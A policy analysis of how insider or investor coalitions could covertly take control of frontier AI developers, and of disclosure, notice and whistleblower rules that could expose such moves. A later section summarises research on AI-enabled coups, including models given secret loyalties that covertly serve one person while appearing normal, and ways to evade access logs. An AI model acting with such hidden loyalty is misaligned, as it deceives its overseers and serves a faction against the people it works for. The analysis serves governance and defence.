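None of this separates early exposure from late exposure, because nearly all the campaigns became public at about the same stage. *Antitrust, Anti-Activism* (Partnoy 2026) describes the study that comes closest to separating them, by Partnoy and three co-authors. It uses the difference between two disclosure rules. The Schedule 13D threshold is 5% of a company, but the antitrust threshold is a sum of money, so investors in large companies reach the antitrust threshold first. At the 2026 figure of $133.9 million, this happens in any company worth more than about $2.7 billion.

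The study compares similar companies on either side of the point where the two rules cross. Activists were about 10% less likely to target a company if the antitrust rule would have forced them to disclose first. This is good evidence that earlier disclosure discourages some attempts, because the companies are otherwise so alike.

However, it measures who tries, not who fails after trying. The antitrust filing also brings a fee and a waiting period, so exposure may account for only part of the 10%. And a hedge fund deterred from targeting one company can pick another, while a coalition inside OpenAI has no equivalent target, so early disclosure would probably deter fewer of its members.

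The SEC's 2023 reform, which shortened the Schedule 13D deadline, could provide a more direct test, but no study appears to have compared how often activists succeeded before and after it. Such a comparison might still reveal little about private companies, because the reform moved the deadline by only a few days, whereas a voting pact at a private company may stay hidden for months.

### Do private investors watch more closely?

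A coalition at a private developer may face fewer but better-informed opponents. Someone with $5,000 of a listed company's shares has little reason to study its bylaws. A fund with $5 billion in a private developer can pay lawyers to do so, and it may have a board seat or a veto. In *Dynamic Views of Startup Governance and Failure*, Pollman (2025) writes that early scholarship on start-ups treated venture investors as monitors who use contracts and governance rights to deal with founders who know more than the investors do.

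A private company's power to refuse share transfers also protects its board about as well as a poison pill would, and the board doesn't have to notice the threat first.

Opponents of a coalition can also organise in secret at a private company. If investors with 20% of a listed company agreed to vote together against a coalition, they would have to file a Schedule 13D of their own. The five investors who forced out Uber's Travis Kalanick in 2017 could prepare without filing one because Uber was still private.

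#### Why investors may not object

All this assumes that investors want to know and are willing to act. Broughman and Wansley argue in *Risk-Seeking Governance* that venture capital firms compete for the best founders by promising to be lenient. Founders agree to take large risks with the company, and investors offer them job security and early chances to sell shares in return. A venture capital firm known for treating founders well gets into better deals, but it monitors less than it should. People outside the bargain bear some of the risk without compensation.

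A firm like that could learn of a founder's plan to take control of the board and say nothing, because it is competing with rivals for a place in the founder's next funding round. This pressure to stay silent eases when money is scarce, so OpenAI's trouble filling its latest round may let new investors demand stronger rights than earlier investors got.

In *The Unicorn Governance Trap* (2017), Renee Jones, a law professor who later ran the SEC division that reviews companies' filings, argued more broadly that very large start-ups can escape both kinds of oversight. Their founders keep enough power to resist investors, and staying private spares the companies the disclosure and market pressure that listed companies face.

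Late investors also tend to have weaker rights than early ones. According to a Mondaq commentary on Pollman's work, start-up boards usually begin under the founders' control and move towards shared or investor control, but many later investors want only a financial return and are less likely to monitor the company. A developer that raises tens of billions of dollars needs many such investors.

Some investors don't appear on the share register because they invest through pooled vehicles, whose managers normally cast the votes. A person who controlled three vehicles with 3% each would have 9% of the votes under three names. At a listed company, that person would have to disclose the combined stake. At a private one, the other investors would see three small holders and might not ask who was behind them. In August 2025, OpenAI warned the public about firms that offered exposure to its shares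 through such vehicles without its consent, and said it wouldn't recognise the transfers. This protects OpenAI against outsiders, but an insider could still combine votes through vehicles it has approved.

The blood-testing company Theranos is a discouraging example for the monitoring theory. It raised more than $700 million while private, some of it from very wealthy families who could have afforded any amount of checking, but it was a newspaper, not an investor, that exposed the problems with its technology in 2015. The case involved product fraud rather than a contest for control, but the investors had the money and motive that the theory relies on. *Behind Closed Doors*, from the Foster School of Business, points out that private boards make headlines only when scandals erupt. Outsiders therefore hear mostly about the failures, because investors who quietly block a bad plan leave no public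 record.

Private investors probably provide better protection than public shareholders when two or three of them have real vetoes and no ties to the coalition, and worse protection when a founder controls the votes or investors are competing to get in. OpenAI fits neither description neatly. Microsoft's large stake gives it a strong reason to watch closely, but it cannot appoint directors. In 2023 its influence came from its offer to hire Altman and his staff, which made their threat to leave believable.

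### When opponents know but can't stop it

Shareholders in a listed company can learn about a control move without having any power over it. Anthropic's founders, who control 50.1% of the general vote, could carry an ordinary resolution even if every public shareholder learned of it a month ahead and voted against it. Shareholders knew this when they bought their shares. The founders' plan also went ahead despite leaking early.

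The effect of an extra month's warning therefore depends on what the coalition still lacks. The last column of this table contains judgements.

| What the coalition still needs | What opponents could do with an extra month | Likely effect on its chances |
|---|---|---|
| More shares | Adopt a pill, or refuse share transfers at a private company | Lower |
| Other shareholders' votes | Campaign against the plan or offer a compromise | Lower if the plan is unpopular; higher if it is popular |
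| One more director's vote | Win over the undecided director | Much lower |
| Nothing, because it has most of the votes | Sue, resign or go to the press | Little change, unless the company depends on the people who object |
| Access to the AI systems | Refuse or revoke the permissions | Much lower, if someone outside the coalition still has authority over them |

Outvoted shareholders can still sue if a controller enriches himself at their expense, and a judge can sometimes undo what he has done. But a lawful decision doesn't become unlawful because most of the other shareholders dislike it. When shareholders are outvoted on a lawful decision, the most useful opponents may be those without votes, such as engineers, large customers and the companies that supply the computing power.

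Employees can help stop a coalition only if they learn of its plan in time. An engineer who learns on Monday that three colleagues plan to lock everyone else out of a model on Friday can alert the security team, which can remove those colleagues' access. If the engineer doesn't find out until the following Monday, the security team may already be locked out.

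## What rules would shorten the window without a stock market listing?

A few changes to New York's ownership list would probably achieve the most for the least effort. If the state set a deadline for updates, asked about voting agreements and published the answers, a pact among large investors could become public within a week instead of after several months. With prompt reports of charter changes, a quiet rewrite of the voting rules could become public just as quickly. Neither measure would reveal who can give orders to the AI systems, but a stock market listing doesn't reveal that either.

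The entries in this table are judgements.

| Proposal | Moves it would reveal | Who would learn | How soon | Main cost | Easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC reporting for very large private companies | Stakes, pacts, board and charter changes | The public | As at a listed company, once registered | Full compliance | Keep the number of holders down |
| Event reports for frontier developers | Board, charter and special-share changes | The public | 4 business days after | Small | Agree privately, outside the company |
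| A stronger New York list | Stakes and pacts above 5% | A state office, and the public if it publishes | 5 business days after | Small | Hide the pact from the developer |
| Advance notice to attorneys general | Changes to formal rules | An official | About 30 days before | Delay | Change the people, not the rules |
| Voluntary publication | Changes to published documents | The public | As the company chooses | Almost none | Stop publishing |
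| Protected reports by staff | Anything staff notice | A regulator or the directors | Unpredictable | Small | Involve fewer staff |

### Making very large private companies report

In October 2021 Allison Herren Lee, then an SEC commissioner, said about 900 private companies were worth at least $1 billion, up from 39 in 2013, according to Cooley PubCo's *SEC Commissioners Speak* (2021). She called for a new definition of "holder of record", the term under which a fund with hundreds of investors can count as one shareholder. Lee wanted companies to count the investors behind a registered name, possibly including those in pooled vehicles. Seven vehicles with 300 investors each, which count as seven holders today, could then count as 2,100, enough to make a company register with the SEC.

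A developer that had to register would face nearly all the disclosure rules that a listed company faces, so this reform would cover both voting pacts and charter changes. But because of the yearly count and the time allowed for registering, a rule adopted in mid-2027 would not require a developer to register until around the end of April 2028, by which time OpenAI hopes to have listed.

It's also doubtful that the SEC could do this alone. Lee said its authority was clear, and several law professors agreed, but Platt (2022), in *Legal Guardrails for a Unicorn Crackdown*, argues that Congress allowed the agency to redefine the term only to prevent circumvention. Other sections of the same Act refer to "beneficial owners", which suggests that Congress deliberately chose the narrower phrase here. Democrats also tried and failed at least four times to write the wider power into the JOBS Act. The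 Supreme Court's ruling in *Loper Bright* (2024) that courts should no longer defer to an agency's view of an unclear statute has probably strengthened Platt's reading. The SEC never formally proposed Lee's change.

Congress could instead require disclosure based on a company's size. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wants a statute that would make large, widely held companies public. Platt describes an earlier proposal, made by Renee Jones in 2017, to require disclosure from companies worth more than $35 million with over 100 beneficial owners, unless they strictly limited share transfers. The $35 million threshold is low enough to cover many ordinary start-ups, while the exception might exempt OpenAI, which already refuses to recognise transfers it hasn't approved. A rule meant for AI developers would need a much higher threshold and no such exception.

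Congress has been moving the other way. Congress Docket's *Small Business Relief Act* (2025) tracks a House bill, reported out of committee in December 2025, that would exclude institutional investors from the holder count. The House has also passed a broader bill to loosen securities rules, 302 to 123, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Incentivizing New Ventures and Economic Strength Through Capital Formation (INVEST) Act*.

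### What the SEC wants in 2026

The present SEC is trying to attract companies to the public markets by requiring less of them. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting* (2026), Atkins presents half-yearly reports as part of an agenda to encourage companies "to go and stay public". The United States has about 4,700 exchange-listed companies, down from roughly 7,800 in 1997, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026). The firm expects some final rules in early 2027. One proposal would give every newly listed company at least five years of lighter duties, which would apparently apply to OpenAI if it listed, whatever its size. The relief mostly concerns audits and executive pay, so it wouldn't hide a change of control.

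A November SEC proposal on executive pay would also narrow which executive departures companies must report on Form 8-K. They must now report when any "named executive officer" leaves, a group that generally has at least five members, but the proposal would limit this to the chief executive and the finance chief. The SEC expects about 695 fewer filings a year, according to Akin's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul Of Executive Compensation Disclosure* (2026). An AI developer might then not have to report the departure of a highly paid head of research whom a coalition had pushed out.

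Mondaq's *SEC Commissioners Debate Preferred Scope of Exemptions*, a reply to Lee, suggests making registration cheaper instead of forcing more companies to register. This approach deserves serious consideration, because anything that brought OpenAI to market six months sooner would expose it to the full set of duties earlier than Lee's reform could. But compliance costs can hardly be keeping a company valued at $852 billion private. Schiffrin (2026), in testimony to Congress, objects that the SEC has spent a year curtailing investors' rights and has reduced enforcement to its lowest level in a decade. This matters because a coalition may ignore a deadline that nobody enforces.

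A new federal duty for private companies therefore looks unlikely soon. The SEC has only two commissioners left, both Republicans, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for October 2026* (2026). A&O Shearman doubts that all the current changes will outlast this administration, so a new duty could become more likely after January 2029.

The SEC has become stricter, though, about investors who act together. In October 2026 it published a report on Climate Action 100+, an investor organisation, and the 2021 contest for ExxonMobil's board. Legal 500's *SEC Issues Section 21(a) Report On Investor Coalitions* (2026) explains that the agency took no enforcement action but said that alerting members to coming votes and pressing them to conform may be evidence of an unspoken agreement. New York could use the same reasoning.

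### A better list in New York

New York's law already requires large private developers to list their 5% owners, but it sets no specific deadline for updates and has no clear rule on voting pacts. The state could probably fix most of these gaps without a new statute. Under the text from the New York State Senate, the office that receives the list decides what information its form requires, and it could use its rulemaking power to set a deadline of five business days and to publish the list.

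In the earlier example, two investors with 4% each make a pact on 1 March 2027. With these changes, OpenAI would have to report the pact by 8 March, instead of perhaps at the start of 2029.

The SEC's definition of a group would need some adjustment for private companies. In a typical venture financing, the main investors all sign one agreement to elect the directors each is entitled to name. Under the SEC's test, this could make them a single group with most of the votes, and listing them that way would not reveal a smaller faction of, say, three investors. The form should therefore include the text of the common agreement and, separately, any pact that only some of the holders have joined.

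Such a rule should also exempt ordinary dealmaking. SEC staff guidance of November 2026 offers a usable exception, described in National Law Review's *SEC Staff Eases Section 13(d) Group Formation Concerns*. Investors may negotiate an offering together through a lead investor without forming a group, provided each decides and signs for itself and nothing obliges them to act together afterwards.

Two weaknesses would remain. First, New York puts the duty to disclose on the developer, which may not know about the investors' pact, whereas investors must file a Schedule 13D themselves. A developer could reduce this problem by making every shareholder promise, as a condition of holding shares, to tell it about any voting agreement. Second, a coalition of directors and executives could stay far below the 5% line. Asking who can appoint or remove a director, block the choice of chief executive,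 or vote a special share would reveal more than asking about percentages.

#### Would publication help the wrong people?

A hostile bidder can also use a public list of owners to find shareholders to approach. This objection is weaker for a private developer than for a listed one, because the bidder usually needs the company's approval to buy shares.

A better objection is that the rule would harm useful coalitions. The investors who pushed Travis Kalanick out of Uber could prepare without warning him, and a five-day deadline might have given him time to divide them. New York could receive reports of pacts in confidence and publish them after 60 days or when the investors act, whichever comes first. But then the early report would shorten the hidden window only if the office could oppose the move or was allowed to warn somebody who could. A legislature would have to decide whether it worries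 more about reckless chief executives or about investors who want to replace careful ones, and the evidence so far doesn't settle that.

### Event reports for frontier developers

A state or Congress could also require event reports modelled on Form 8-K without applying the rest of securities law. A developer would have four business days to announce a new director or chief executive, a change to its charter or bylaws, or the transfer of a special share. If xAI gave up its benefit status on 9 May 2024, this rule would have made the change public by 15 May 2024 instead of 25 August 2025.

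The list of events that must be disclosed could copy Form 8-K's and add a new trustee, a founder's departure from a body like Anthropic's Founder LLC, and a change in the committee that nominates directors. Even a listed company can leave these events hidden until its next proxy statement. Naming each event would help, because a duty to report "material" changes lets people who may belong to the coalition decide what is material.

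Cost is a weak argument against requiring event reports. The SEC expects its executive pay proposal to save an average company about $244,000 a year, according to Akin. A handful of short notices is unlikely to cost that much, but even if it did, the cost would be about 0.05% of revenue for a developer at New York's $500 million revenue threshold.

That threshold creates its own gap, because a developer can have a powerful model and almost nothing to sell. Safe Superintelligence, for instance, initially planned to release no product until it had built a safe superintelligence. A threshold based on computing power alone would cover such a company once it trained a large enough model.

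Event reports would still come after the act, and they would miss any agreement that the coalition kept outside the company.

### Notice before the change

OpenAI has promised Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant governance changes. A statute could require the same of every large developer, with a fixed notice period of perhaps 30 days. Of the proposals here, only this one would reliably give someone time to act before a charter amendment took effect.

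But the official also needs the power to act on the notice. Delaware's attorney general has authority over OpenAI because she oversees charitable assets. At an ordinary Delaware public benefit corporation, only shareholders with at least 2% of the stock can sue over the company's stated benefit, though the threshold is lower at some listed companies. A notice law would therefore have to give the attorney general the right to sue, or require her to pass the notice on to every director and voting shareholder.

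A month's waiting period could also disrupt funding rounds, which often require a charter amendment to create the new shares. The law could exempt amendments that don't change the rules for electing and removing directors. It should also exempt dismissals, since a board that discovers fraud must be able to remove the chief executive the same day. An obvious way around the duty would then be to replace directors one at a time without changing the rules.

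Delaware would risk losing companies if it acted alone, because they can reincorporate elsewhere, as Twitter did when it merged into a Nevada company. New York's law is harder to escape because it applies to developers that operate in the state, wherever they are incorporated. Reincorporating abroad wouldn't exempt a company from an SEC rule if Americans hold most of its votes and its leadership, assets or administration are mainly in the United States, because the agency would still treat it as domestic. A state that tried to delay corporate decisions, rather than just require their disclosure, would probably be sued, because courts usually leave a company's internal affairs to the state where it is incorporated.

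### Publishing the rules voluntarily

A private developer could publish its charter, bylaws, trust agreement and shareholder voting agreements on its website without waiting for any of these rules. Anyone can already buy the charter from Delaware, so publishing it would reveal little. Outsiders would learn more from the other documents, because they contain powers that no register shows.

The promise lasts only as long as the people in charge want to keep it. A company could make it more binding by adding a charter clause that prevents any change to the rules for electing directors from taking effect until the text has been on its website for 30 days. The same waiting period would have to apply to changes to the clause itself, or a coalition could delete it first. Delaware gives companies wide freedom over their charters, and a court would probably uphold such a clause, though it seems to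 be untested. Side agreements could still remain secret.

Companies rarely bind themselves this way voluntarily, but investors in a new funding round could insist on it. Shareholders of Alphabet or Meta can also use Rule 14a-8 to put proposals in the company's proxy statement, including requests for more disclosure about AI. The SEC proposed abolishing the rule in September 2026, according to A&O Shearman.

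### Who can direct the AI systems

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that a very small group that commands advanced AI could seize power in a country, because the AI could replace the soldiers, officials and engineers whose cooperation a coup has always required. Leaders of an AI project could also keep the best systems to themselves, or give a model a secret loyalty, so that it covertly serves one person while appearing to behave normally.

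Their advice to developers is mostly technical. Developers should write rules that forbid models from assisting a coup, have several independent groups test whether the models comply, and audit the models, training data and code for secret loyalties. Developers' security should be strong enough to stop their own senior executives from accessing a model without safeguards. They should share information about what their models can do, what rules the models follow and how they use their computing power. They should give several independent parties access to the most capable systems, so that no small group has exclusive access.

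Governments should require these measures through regulation and procurement, and build enough expertise in both the legislature and the executive to oversee the developers. The paper also recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and avoid a centralised AI project unless other risks make it necessary.

None of these main recommendations concerns shareholdings. An ownership report shows who can appoint the directors, but a coalition of executives may not need them. To expose a change in command, a developer would have to disclose who can open the weights of an unreleased model, remove its safeguards or redirect a large block of computing power. It could publish its rule for granting access, for example that two people from different teams must approve it, and say who may waive the rule. The names should probably stay confidential, because a public list would also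 help thieves and foreign spies choose targets.

Changes to access permissions need faster disclosure than changes to a charter, because an administrator can make them in minutes. New York's law gives a developer 30 days to publish a material change to its safety framework. An automatic alert to every director and an outside auditor would be more useful, along with a copy of the access log that nobody in the company can edit. This would cost little for a company that already keeps such logs. A coalition could avoid detection by running a copy of the model on machines the log doesn't cover, so the auditor would also need to see where the company's computing power is being used.

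#### Protecting staff who report

Until such alerts exist, an engineer is the person most likely to expose this kind of move. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees of frontier developers who report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The report must concern a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share its reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone the report accuses. A director outside the coalition could therefore learn of a move within about three months of a report, without anyone going to the press.

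SB 53 only partly covers a struggle for control. Its special protection applies to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which may leave out the engineer who administers permissions. A secret pact among directors isn't a catastrophic risk as the Act defines it. But a large developer must publish how it protects unreleased weights from insiders and must follow its own framework, so covered staff could safely report a chief executive who bypassed those controls. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report suspected legal violations.

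New York's AI law has no whistleblower protection, but a federal bill would provide some nationwide. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover contractors as well as employees. It would also protect reports of security lapses that could let someone acquire advanced AI "by theft or other means", which might cover an insider copying the model weights. The bill's status in December 2026 is unconfirmed. Neither SB 53 nor this bill is designed to protect an employee who goes straight to a newspaper.

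SEC rules already give staff some protection by forbidding companies, including private ones, from impeding reports of possible securities violations to the agency. A developer that sold shares while concealing who controlled it might be committing such a violation.

Protection could shorten the window considerably. If it raised each person's monthly chance of speaking up from 1% to 3%, a change of permissions known to three people would stay secret for just under a year on average, instead of almost three years. These figures are illustrative. Members of the coalition are the people least likely to use a hotline, so most of the benefit would come from colleagues whose help they needed. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect AI to make such colleagues less necessary. If a chief executive can have an AI system rewrite the permissions instead of asking an engineer, preventing or exposing the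 change depends on the system refusing or on someone outside the coalition reading a log.
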